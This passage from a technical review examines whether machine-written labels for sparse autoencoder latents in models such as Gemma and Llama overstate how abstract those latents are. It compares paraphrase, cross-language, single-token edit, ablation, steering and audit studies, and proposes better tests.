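| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The English column is the closest to a simple paraphrase test, with miss rates between 7% and 15%. The Serbian miss rate, averaged over both scripts, rises from 21% at layer 16 to 30% at layer 53, where it is about four times the English rate. Labels from Gemini Flash Lite, Neuronpedia's default explainer, gave a similar pattern.

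A typical miss involved a layer 40 latent labeled "Olympic athletes". It fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, in Russian and in Serbian written in Latin script, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic. Both Serbian versions contain the same words, so meaning can't explain the difference.

Replacing the original Serbian sentences with paraphrases changed the miss rates by at most three points, so language and script mattered much more than word choice, and the Serbian misses don't show that these latents track particular words. Karne suggests that the latents work best on the forms the model saw most in training. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. Karne's explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Gemma may represent the same content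 less clearly in Serbian, or a related latent may fire in place of the missing one. Some misses may not be the latent's failure at all, because Karne's manual check found that the missed sentence often didn't contain the concept in the label.

A low miss rate means little if the latent fires on everything. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) therefore measures how often a latent stays active on a true paraphrase and subtracts how often it fires on a paraphrase of some other text. Karne's data allow a similar calculation with unrelated English sentences. At layer 16, the latents fired on 85.2% of the paraphrases and 21.7% of the unrelated sentences, a gap of 64 points. At layer 53, the figures were 92.7% and 5.5%, a gap of 87 points. The layer 53 latents were more reliable under rewording and more selective, at least in English.

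### Why the two studies give such different results

The results would be compatible even if both studies had tested the same latents. Karne's English miss rates range from 7.3% to 14.8%. Ma and colleagues' search requires three misses. With 50 independent, ordinary paraphrases, a latent would have a 72% chance of producing at least three misses at the lowest rate and a 98% chance at the highest. A targeted search should find them sooner.

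Karne's latents differed, however, in that they had to fire on the same content in English and Russian. This requirement excludes nearly all latents that track an English word, because the word does not appear in the Russian sentence. It therefore removes most of the latents for which a conceptual label would be badly wrong, which lowers the miss rates. The requirement is sensible for Karne's question, which is whether latents that seem to track meaning do so in other languages, but the resulting miss rates cannot be used to predict how a randomly chosen latent would respond to rewording.

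The selection also favors English and Russian over Serbian. Each latent had already fired on one English and one Russian version of the sentence, so it was likely to fire on another version in either language. The selection used neither Serbian script, so Karne treats the gap between Serbian and the other languages as an upper bound. For the same reason, the bias does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts.

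Reading the activations only at the last token affects which latents enter the pool. The sentences Karne prints end in punctuation, so the last token is usually a full stop or a quotation mark. A latent that fires on the word "ceremony" is normally inactive by then and is left out. This favors latents that carry information about the whole sentence, which probably makes the miss rates look better.

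Reading latents only at the last token has two other effects. First, the texts often end with the same punctuation mark, so latents that respond to the mark or to the end of a sentence can raise the overlap. The baseline of 0.13 includes some of this effect, but the 0.63 has no comparable baseline. Second, the miss rates rise because a latent counts as missing a sentence even if it fired earlier on the relevant word. For example, a latent for musical instruments could fire on the word for "bow" in a Serbian sentence and still count as a miss.

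Karne also tried combining activations from every token. Taking the maximum pushed overlap close to 1 throughout, while averaging gave erratic results across layers. Reading the last token was the only option that clearly separated related texts from unrelated ones. It was a reasonable choice for measuring overlap, but it doesn't show how often the latents fire somewhere in a reworded sentence.

Ma and colleagues made nearly the opposite choices. They did not require their latents to fire across different wordings or languages, and they measured each latent by its highest activation anywhere in the text. Using the highest activation makes false positives easier to find, because one strongly activating token is enough, but it makes false negatives harder to find, because the latent has to stay nearly inactive on every token. Each of their false negatives is therefore stronger evidence than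 one of Karne's misses, although the search provides little information about how often such misses occur in ordinary text.

The most informative next experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could take a random sample of latents with conceptual labels, write paraphrases without trying to stop the latents from activating, have people check that the meaning is preserved, and record activations on every token. This would give a miss rate for conceptual labels in general, which neither study provides.

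### Testing latents on imitations of their own examples

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes another average-case test, which starts from texts that activate the latent. The researchers collected 15 such passages per latent and shortened each to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. They marked the activating tokens and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages similar to these. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires, so a latent with a sensitivity of 0.8 misses 20% of them.

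The model that wrote the texts was not given a label. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label had made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. After inspecting samples, the researchers concluded the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise. This suggests that a label can be a worse guide to a latent than the examples it was based on.

The main test used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of the 1,347 whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. A high label score therefore does not guarantee that a latent will fire on new texts like the ones that produced the label.

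Human annotators confirmed that poor imitations were not the main cause. They compared 62 texts that failed to activate a latent with real activating examples, without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the latent. Position in the text may explain some of the remaining misses. Eight high-scoring latents had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the new passages often began with the words meant to activate the latent.

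Wider SAEs had less sensitive latents. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with about a million. The trend remained when the researchers adjusted for how often the latents fired. This trend is consistent with feature absorption, which is also more common in wider SAEs.

These averages leave out many latents. The researchers kept only latents that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their own shortened passages. In the Gemma SAEs, the second rule removed 51% to 79% of the latents that passed the first. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, it removed 36% and raised the average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. A latent that needs more than a few words of context is likely to fail the second rule, so the results mostly concern latents with simple, local triggers.

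Sensitivity also does not distinguish token latents from concept latents, because the new texts usually keep the important words. The model is prompted to preserve whatever the examples have in common. If a latent's examples all contain "watermelon", so do the new texts. For the invented "wait" latent, GPT-4.1-mini would probably write more corrections that begin with "wait", so the latent's sensitivity would be very high whatever its label.

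Low sensitivity is more informative. If the latent does not fire on text that contains both the word and the theme, then the label "the word 'watermelon'" may be too broad, and so may any label that names a concept. Researchers could turn the method into a paraphrase test by telling the model to keep the theme but avoid the marked tokens.

### Changing a single token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) ran worst-case and average-case tests on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In the worst-case tests, they changed one token of a short text or added one at the end, using an automated search to find the token with the greatest effect. Before reading the activations, they added the phrase "The previous sentence is about" so that the last position would represent the content of the text.

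Li and colleagues measured overlap as the share of the most active latents that two texts have in common. In layer 30 of Gemma-2-9B, one well-chosen token reduced the overlap between the original and altered texts to about 20–30%. In another setting, replacing "Depot" with the programming term "UITableView" in the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" left an overlap of 24%. When they targeted individual latents, the search could switch more than 60% of the selected ones on or off, and it succeeded about 90% of the time when the aim was to silence them.

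The search could stop a latent from firing without changing the word it fired on. One latent in Gemma-2-9B responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Its strongest example describes a man who was stabbed several times and then hurled a radio at a post. When the search replaced "several" with "Mesozoic", the latent no longer fired on "hurled". A label that only listed those verbs would also have been incomplete, because the latent depended on earlier context too.

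Li and colleagues checked whether the edits had changed the model's own representation of the text. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to detect one broad property per dataset, such as whether a headline was about business. After the edits, the classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The researchers conclude that the activations kept the main concept while the set of active latents changed a great deal.

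However, these edits don't hold the meaning constant. Putting "UITableView" in a headline adds a programming term, so some new latents should fire. The classifiers would not detect this change, because each one checks only one broad property. The results are good evidence that an adversary can manipulate the latents, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone rewords a text and keeps its meaning.

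A second experiment with synonyms is closer to a paraphrase test. GPT-4.1-mini produced 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, the most active latents overlapped with those for the original text by 66% to 73%, depending on the model and SAE, so replacing one word changed about 30% of them. Yet none of the individual latents that Li and colleagues had selected switched on or off.

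How the latents were selected explains much of this contrast. The researchers tested whether a synonym could switch off the five latents that were most active on the text, whose activations had to drop the most. They then tested whether it could activate the five with the lowest activation, many of which may never fire on any input. The changes in overlap must therefore have come from other latents, probably ones that were only weakly active. Karne found such latents at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, where about 12% of active latents were within 10% of the threshold below which they switch off.

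Miss rates would be more useful for judging labels if researchers reported them separately for strong and weak activations. If a latent labeled "Olympic athletes" barely fires on a sentence and doesn't fire on a paraphrase, that is much weaker evidence against the label than a drop from near the latent's maximum to zero. Karne's miss rates count both cases equally. Ma and colleagues started from strongly activating passages, so their false negatives are mostly large drops, but Gemini wrote the paraphrases to cause those drops.

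## Can a latent that fires on a few tokens still stand for a concept?

A latent that fires on a few tokens can still stand for a concept in two ways. It may fire on a word only when the word has a particular meaning or appears in a particular kind of text. Or it may fire on one word but change the model's output in ways that reflect a broader idea. In both cases, the label "the word X" leaves out something important, though a purely conceptual label may still be too broad.

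### What a latent can add to its token

The clearest concept latents don't depend on any one token. The Golden Gate Bridge latent that Templeton and colleagues described in 2024 fired on text about the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Karne later found that English sentences and their Russian paraphrases activate many of the same latents in Gemma-3-27B.

Latents that fire only on a particular token are harder to judge. One example is Bricken and colleagues' latent for "the" in mathematical prose. The word alone reveals almost nothing about a text's subject. Suppose that 1% of text is mathematical, that "the" is equally common everywhere, and that the latent fires on 80% of the occurrences of "the" in mathematical text and 0.1% of those elsewhere. About 89% of the latent's activations would then be in mathematical text, so the latent would carry information about the subject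 that the word alone does not.

Whether "mathematical prose" is a fair label depends on the unit of text. The latent doesn't fire on most tokens in a mathematical passage. But if the passage contains "the" five times and each occurrence has an independent 80% chance of activating the latent, at least one will do so 99.97% of the time. Someone who records only the highest activation in each passage would conclude that the latent detects mathematics almost perfectly. They would see the mistake if they tested a Russian translation, because Russian has no articles to activate the latent. The label "'the' in mathematical prose" is accurate for both tokens and passages.

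### Words with several senses

Words with several senses allow the reverse of a paraphrase test, in which the token stays the same while the meaning changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation by Minegishi and colleagues that uses such words to measure how well SAEs separate meanings. The evaluation exposed limitations in widely used SAE designs.

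The same idea can test a single latent. Take an invented latent that fires on "spring" and has the label "the season of spring". Three kinds of text separate the possible explanations:

| Text | Latent tracks the word | Latent tracks the word in one sense | Latent tracks the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spring" meaning the season | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "Spring" meaning a metal coil | Fires | Silent | Silent |
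| "The months after winter" | Silent | Silent | Fires |

Clues to the meaning have to come before "spring", because the model cannot use later words when it processes that token. The tester also needs to separate sense from topic. Sentences about the season often mention flowers or April, so the latent could be responding to "spring" in texts about gardening. The sentence "In April the gardener oiled the gate's rusty spring" keeps the topic but changes the sense. If the latent fires there, it probably doesn't depend on the word's sense.

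Only the test in the last row of the table can support the label as written. A latent that passes the test in the second row but fails the one in the third still distinguishes between meanings of a word, and "the word 'spring', meaning the season" would describe it well.

### Removing a latent

These tests show when a latent fires, but not what the model does with it. Latent ablation addresses the second question. Wherever a latent fires, Cho and colleagues subtract its contribution from the activations and run the rest of the model as usual:

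$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

They then measure the change in the logit of the latent's own token. A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. They average this change over all positions where the latent fires in 4,096 short web texts, and compare it with the effect of removing other latents of similar activation strength.

The drop was significantly larger for the token latents in 178 of 208 layer tests, but the results varied by model and SAE family:

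| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Tokens that kept roughly the same rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
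| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

Most of these effects are tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers the odds of the token by about 0.2%, while the median change in Llama-3.1-8B lowers them by 31%. The significance tests show only that the drops are consistent. Effects were generally much stronger in later layers in the Gemma models, but the average effect in Llama-3.1-8B was largest in layer 1. Only 13% of latents for ordinary nouns changed their token's logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of latents for numbers.

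The last column gives the share of latents whose token stayed within twice its original rank after the latent was removed, with the rank read directly from the activations at the same layer. Cho and colleagues interpret the high LlamaScope figures as redundancy, with other latents making up for the missing one. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the large drop in the final logit for Llama-3.1-8B. A stable rank can also mean that the removal had little effect at that layer, since the rank was stable for at least 99.96% of the comparison latents.

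Even within one model, the effect of removing a token latent depends on the SAE. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. A finding about how much the model relies on a token latent therefore applies only to the SAE tested.

These experiments show a link between the latent and its token, but they cannot show that the latent has no other effects. A language model predicts the next token, so if a latent fires on "triangle", the test measures the probability the model gives to another "triangle" coming next, but not the probability it gives to "angle", "square" or "hypotenuse". A latent that raised the probability of all these words would pass as easily as one that raised only that of "triangle".

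Two latents in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, from different SAEs, both track "operatorname", a command for typesetting mathematics. Neuronpedia labels one "mathematical operators and functions" and the other "the string operatorname". The second label better describes the trigger. To find out whether the first describes its latent's effect, researchers would have to measure how removing that latent affects other mathematical terms.

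### Labels based on what a latent promotes

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for labeling a latent from its effects on output. One, VocabProj, gives the explainer the tokens that the latent's decoder vector most directly promotes. Another, TokenChange, uses the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the latent. A shorter account, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, reports that labels from both methods consistently beat labels from top-activating examples on tests of output, and often came close to them on tests of when the latent fires. Combining all three kinds of label worked best on both kinds of test.

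Gur-Arieh and colleagues also observed that the output-based label is often an abstraction of the input-based one. An abstract label can therefore describe a latent's effect correctly even when it misdescribes what makes the latent fire. Suppose a latent fires only on "freezer" but promotes "ice", "frozen" and "chilled". The label "cold things" would be too broad for the trigger but would describe the effect fairly. Short labels rarely specify whether they describe the trigger or the effect.

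Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, separate the two by using only the model's and the SAE's weights. For each latent they compute two lists of scores, with one score per token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell_E = W_E\, w_i^{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad \ell_U = W_U^\top\, \mathrm{norm}\left(w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}\right)$$

$W_E$ holds the token embeddings, and $W_U$ converts the final activations into token scores. The list from $W_E$ estimates which tokens make the latent fire, and the list from $W_U$ estimates which tokens the latent promotes.

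The researchers call a latent "semantic" if the top ten tokens on a list have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of Gemma-2 latents meet these criteria when the list contains the tokens they promote, though this figure depends on cutoffs that the researchers set partly by inspection. Because the tokens must have similar spellings, many of these "semantic" latents are closer to token latents than to concept latents.

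In the examples from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, one latent promotes "Ex", "EX" and "exc", which have little in common besides their letters. Another promotes forms of "your" along with equivalents in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. Shared spelling can't explain this second list, so the list is good evidence that the latent's effect depends on meaning, at least for this word. It does not show that the latent also fires across languages.

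Liu and Deng checked the predicted effects by removing 100 of these latents per layer, each on the prompt that activated it most. The score of the token each latent most promoted changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents that fired at the same position. These effects are far larger than those Cho and colleagues found, probably in part because Liu and Deng measured each latent on its strongest prompt instead of averaging over all its activations.

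Lists of promoted tokens are much less informative for some latents. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early-layer latents directly promote a coherent set of tokens, but many clearly fire on such a set. Their effects depend on what later layers do, so a latent may have a broader role even if its list of promoted tokens is unreadable.

Other latents mainly affect attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. Liu and Deng used the weights to find latents that should make the next layer's attention focus on a few targets. Removing one of these at a position changed attention there a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison latent did. A latent with this role could fire on a single word, but neither that word nor a related concept would describe what the latent does.

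### Effects that depend on the context

A concept latent rarely has the same effect everywhere. Hoang and colleagues removed individual latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and compared the resulting changes in all token scores. One group of latents helped the model recall which country a city is in. The other was active while the model copied words, followed rules or translated using examples in the prompt.

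Across three SAE designs, only 25 of the 10,632 country latents with enough data to analyze changed the scores in a consistent direction. In the second group, 3 of 239 did. A latent that helps with copying should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so these low counts are not evidence against conceptual labels, and a list of promoted tokens from either prompt would be misleading.

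For such latents, performance on a task is a better measure. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of arbitrary words, and the model had to give the right label when those words appeared again. Removing nine latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine similarly active latents instead left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The words varied from prompt to prompt, so no particular word can explain the drop.

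Some of the latents in this group could still be responding to a fixed token in the prompt's format. Hoang and colleagues selected the group by activation at the last position before the answer, which is always a colon in their printed examples of translation and rule-following. Changing the format while keeping the task the same would show whether those latents respond to the task or to the colon.

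### The dispute over reasoning latents

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, make the strongest case that latents chosen through a few words can represent reasoning. They studied layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They first chose ten words that are much more common in such reasoning than in ordinary solutions, using examples like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" to explain the idea. They then scored each latent:

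$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i(\bar R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\bar R)}$$

Here $\mu_i(R)$ is the latent's average activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and $\mu_i(\bar R)$ is its average everywhere else. $H_i$ measures how evenly the activation is spread over the ten words, from 0 if the latent fires near only one of them to 1 if the spread is perfectly even. A latent for "perhaps" alone therefore cannot get a positive score, though a latent for a small group of hesitation words can.

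The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring latents and judged that 46 tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with each one by adding its decoder vector at twice the latent's maximum activation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, nine latents raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four points. The researchers tested the best nine further, along with one that shortened the model's reasoning.

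The table shows some of the results, with the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens in brackets. AIME 2024 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Latent | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
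| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, is four more problems out of 30. The MATH-500 gains are probably too high, because the researchers used that benchmark to pick the latents. AIME and GPQA are fairer tests, and steering with the six accuracy-boosting latents in the published table raised scores on both. But the table leaves out three of the ten latents, and its only baseline is no steering. Steering with unrelated latents would show whether the gains depend on what these latents track.

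Ma and colleagues argue that even if steering the latent did improve benchmark results, this would not show that the latent represents reasoning, because steering could just make the model write a cue such as "wait". The model might then really check its work, but the latent would only have supplied the cue. They also cite earlier work in which simple changes to a model's wording improved results on the same kinds of benchmark.

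Longer reasoning can't explain every gain, though. Steering with latent 61104 produced the best AIME result, and the model's reasoning was slightly shorter than without steering. The latent could still have helped by changing which words the model wrote, so this result does not settle the dispute.

Ma and colleagues also ran a steering test of their own, with three latents from layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct:

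| Latent | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

A fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is not minimal, although they describe the results as minimal changes or degradations. Guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%, so the steering may have stopped the model from giving valid answers. If so, the drop is weak evidence about what the latent represents.

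The test is also too small to refute the earlier result. It used a different model, one steering strength, and latents that the researchers had not screened for useful effects. Even among Galichin and colleagues' 46 latents, only nine helped on MATH-500, so a random choice of three would miss all nine about half the time.

Ma and colleagues' token injections are more relevant because Ma and colleagues used the same SAE as Galichin and colleagues. Most candidate latents from that SAE reacted at least weakly to inserted tokens, but they were a different selection from the 46 latents in the steering study.

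As further evidence, Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and then continued training it on reasoning text, on the reasoning model, or on both. They counted each of the 46 latents as present if the new SAE had a latent with a similar decoder vector. None was present at the start, and only 4% appeared when they changed the text alone. When they changed both the text and the model, 51% to 60% appeared, depending on which they changed first.

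This makes it less likely that most of the 46 are plain word detectors, because the base model also processes words like "perhaps". But Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could have rotated a latent's direction and hidden a match. A latent for "perhaps" as a reasoning model uses it would show the same pattern, so the result fits token-in-context latents at least as well as latents for reasoning itself.

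A better steering experiment would amplify the latent while blocking the ten words and their close variants. If the model still checked its work more often, the latent would be doing more than producing those words as a cue. A second comparison would insert the same words at the same rate without steering. If that improved accuracy just as much, there would be little reason to think the latent contributes anything beyond the words.

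### Evidence that would justify a conceptual label

A label that names only a concept implies that the latent fires even when a text expresses the concept without the usual tokens. The evidence for the label has to include ordinary texts of this kind, and the latent should fire on most of them. Steering results cannot replace this test, because a latent that fires on only a few tokens can still have a broad effect when steered.

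If the latent fails the test, the concept can still be part of the label. The label can include a sense or setting, as in "'the' in mathematical prose", if the latent does not fire on the same word in other senses or settings. It can include an effect, as in "fires on 'freezer', promotes words about cold", if removing the latent lowers the scores of several such words by more than removing a comparison latent does. For an operation like copying, better evidence would be that removing the latent reduces performance across varied prompts.

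By this standard, the evidence does not yet justify labeling any of the 46 reasoning latents "reflection". The label "words of hesitation and revision in a reasoning model's output" fits what the researchers have shown, though some of the latents may do more.

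## How often do labels overstate abstraction?

There is no reliable estimate yet. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have taken a random sample of latents and tested their machine-written labels on texts that contain the word without the idea, or the idea without the word. The nearest studies count related things, such as how many labels leave out a shared spelling pattern. Their results would fit a true rate of either 5% or 40%.

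### Three experts and one SAE

The case study in *DECODE* comes closest to a direct audit. It covers all 16,384 latents in one SAE from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Three interpretability researchers separately sorted the latents into five categories, using 20 activating examples per latent and labels from three explainers. One category, "Missed Syntax", is for latents whose labels leave out a surface pattern the examples share, such as part of a word.

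The researchers' totals for "Missed Syntax" were 70, 1,187 and 820 latents, or 0.4%, 7.2% and 5.0%. The totals differ so much because each researcher gave a final category to only about a hundred latents by hand, and software extended those decisions to the rest. The software had just three, six and four hand-picked examples of this category to learn from. To check the results, one of the paper's authors recategorized 233 of the latents with help from Claude. The researchers' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 for agreement with this reference set, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the software's scored 0.23 to 0.29.

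In the reference set, 16 of the 233 latents (7%) had labels that missed a surface pattern. This figure is more trustworthy than the three totals, but the software had suggested many of the 233 latents because they were hard to classify, so they are not a random sample.

The 7% probably also undercounts overstated labels. The researchers looked for patterns missing from the combined labels of all three explainers, so two overstated labels could go uncounted if the third was good. They also could not test new texts, so when every example contained both a word and an idea, they could not tell which one the feature responded to. One researcher wanted to enter custom text to test an interpretation, and said that surface patterns were "easier to overlook than semantic ones".

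Examples alone can also lead someone to reject a conceptual label that fits. Another researcher at first rejected the label "missing" because few examples seemed to match it, then noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the same idea.

### Labels that fail to activate their latents

He and colleagues tested labels on new text, using 300 held-out latents per layer, not chosen for any particular behavior. Besides the success rates described earlier, they report a simpler pass-or-fail test. A language model reads a label and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five unrelated ones. The label passes if the first five activate the latent more on average. The table gives the share of labels that failed.

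| Model and layer | Neuronpedia's default labels | GPT-5's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 37% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 31 | 30% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 51% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25 | 44% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-27B, 10 | 33% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-27B, 22 | 62% | 53% |

These failure rates are high for such an easy test, especially since the writer is prompted to include words from the label. But they don't measure how often labels overstate abstraction, because a label can also fail when it names the wrong topic or far too broad a field, or when the latent follows no clear pattern. An overstated label can also pass, since sentences about reconsidering a step will often contain "wait". The rate of overstated labels could therefore be higher or lower than the failure rate.

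The study's human test, described earlier, gives another rough figure. With Neuronpedia's default labels, annotators were right for 31 of 50 latents, compared with an expected 25 from guessing. If they were always right when a label helped and guessed otherwise, the default labels helped for only 24% of latents, compared with 49% for GPT-5's labels and 63% for Claude's. Most default labels were apparently too vague to separate similar texts, though a label can be vague without describing a latent that tracks a word as if it tracked an idea.

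### Labels that contain the token

When a latent is known to track one word, a simple check is whether its label contains that word. Cho and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small, using a case-insensitive search of each Neuronpedia label for the latent's top-activating token.

| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Complete word required? | Latents | Labels containing the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
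| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | No | 5,412 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 81% |

Only 8% of labels for other latents contain the top token, so explainers clearly do identify many token latents. They identify the purest ones most often. The 148 latents in the last row are a subset of the 364 above them, and only about 52% of the labels for the other 216 contain the top token.

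The remaining 36% of the 364, about 131 latents, may include some with accurate labels, because a label can describe a token correctly without containing it. One of the 364 fires most strongly on "commenting" and also on "comment", "comments" and "commented". "Forms of the word 'comment'" would be an excellent label for it, but the search would count that label as a failure because it doesn't contain "commenting". "References to Egypt" would fail for the same reason if a latent's top token were "Egyptian".

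Cho and colleagues also print a few labels for Gemma-2-2B latents. Two latents for "mathbf", a command for bold mathematical symbols, are labeled "mathematical terminologies" and "linear algebra expressions", which both look overstated. A latent for "al", as in "et al.", is labeled "the word et". This label also omits the target token, but it describes a word rather than an idea.

The 64% can also include wrong labels, because a label can contain the token and still add a false concept. He and colleagues give two labels for a Llama-3.1-8B latent that appears to track "has". Neuronpedia's label is "Phrases indicating possession or ownership", while the one from their own system names the verb "has" but adds that it indicates "possession or existence". If the latent also fires on "has arrived", both labels are misleading, but the search would count only Neuronpedia's as a failure. Short tokens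 can also match by accident, as when a search for "al" that ignores word boundaries finds it in "mathematical".

The result is also hard to generalize because nearly all of the 364 latents are in layer 0, and 138 are for proper nouns. For a latent that fires on "Manhattan", naming the word is nearly the same as naming the idea, so there is less opportunity to overstate abstraction.

### Labels that fit their top examples

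Karne checked by hand the labels of a sample of 60 latents from Gemma-3-27B, 15 from each of four layers. Each latent had failed to fire on a Serbian version of a sentence. Karne was the only annotator, so we don't know how often another person would have agreed. Karne could also see the layer and the script.

The label fully described the top-activating examples for 50 of the 60 latents (83%) and at least partly described them for 55 (92%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 82% to 96%.

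An overstated label can still pass this check, since "enduring, eternal states" fits passages that contain "forever" as well as "the word 'forever'" does.

For the second question, Karne checked whether the sentence that the latent had missed contained the labeled concept. It did, at least partly, in only 35 of the 60 cases (58%). In the other 25, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that wasn't about the labeled concept at all. For example, a latent labeled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Many of these labels therefore left out part of what activates the latent, even though they fitted its strongest examples. The missing part is unlikely to be an English word, since the latents also fired in Russian.

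### How many labels name a concept at all

The overall rate of overstated labels is the product of two shares:

$$\text{overstated} = \text{labels that name a concept} \times \text{those that fail the mixed-cell test}$$

Karne's study gives a rough estimate of the first share. A language model classified 5,238 labels written by Claude Sonnet, 67% as describing content (a topic or meaning) and 27% as describing surface features such as spelling, formatting or specific tokens. Of 5,211 labels that Gemini wrote for the same pool of latents, 73% were about content and 19% about surface features. Karne had selected latents that fire in both English and Russian, so a random sample would probably have more surface labels.

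The two explainers differed most at layer 53, where 55% of Sonnet's labels and 70% of Gemini's named content. So at least 15% of the latents there received a content label from Gemini but not from Sonnet. Gemini may have overstated how abstract some of these latents are, but Sonnet may also have been too literal, or the sorting model may have treated two similar labels differently. Whatever the reason, how abstract a latent appears in a catalogue depends partly on which model described it.

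No study has used a random sample to measure what share of concept-naming labels overstate abstraction. If 67% of all labels name a concept, the overall rate would be about 7% if one in ten of those labels overstated abstraction, and 40% if six in ten did.

### Which latents each figure describes

The available figures cannot be averaged because they count different things in different populations. The table includes the token injection results of Ma and colleagues, which are easy to mistake for a rate of bad labels but involved no labels.

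| Figure | Source | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% to 7.2% of latents have labels that miss a surface pattern | *DECODE* | All latents in one SAE, mostly sorted by software |
| 30% to 62% of default labels fail to produce activating sentences | He and colleagues | Held-out latents from six SAEs |
| 36% of labels do not contain the top token | Cho and colleagues | Single-token latents, mostly from layer 0 |
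| 45% to 90% of latents react at least weakly to inserted tokens | Ma and colleagues | Latents selected for being more active on reasoning text |
| 8% of labels do not fit the top examples | Karne | 60 latents that work in English and Russian but missed a Serbian sentence |

Conceptual labels can most easily be wrong for single-token latents, and much less easily for latents that work across languages. A random sample would contain both kinds, along with many latents that are neither.

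### The missing audit

An audit that could settle the question would combine methods that these studies used separately:

1. Draw latents at random from each layer before looking at their labels. Report how many fire too rarely to test.
2. Have two people sort the labels into token claims, token-in-context claims and concept claims, without seeing how the latents behave. Give ambiguous labels such as "story" their own category.
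3. Find each latent's main tokens using activations of every strength, not just the strongest.
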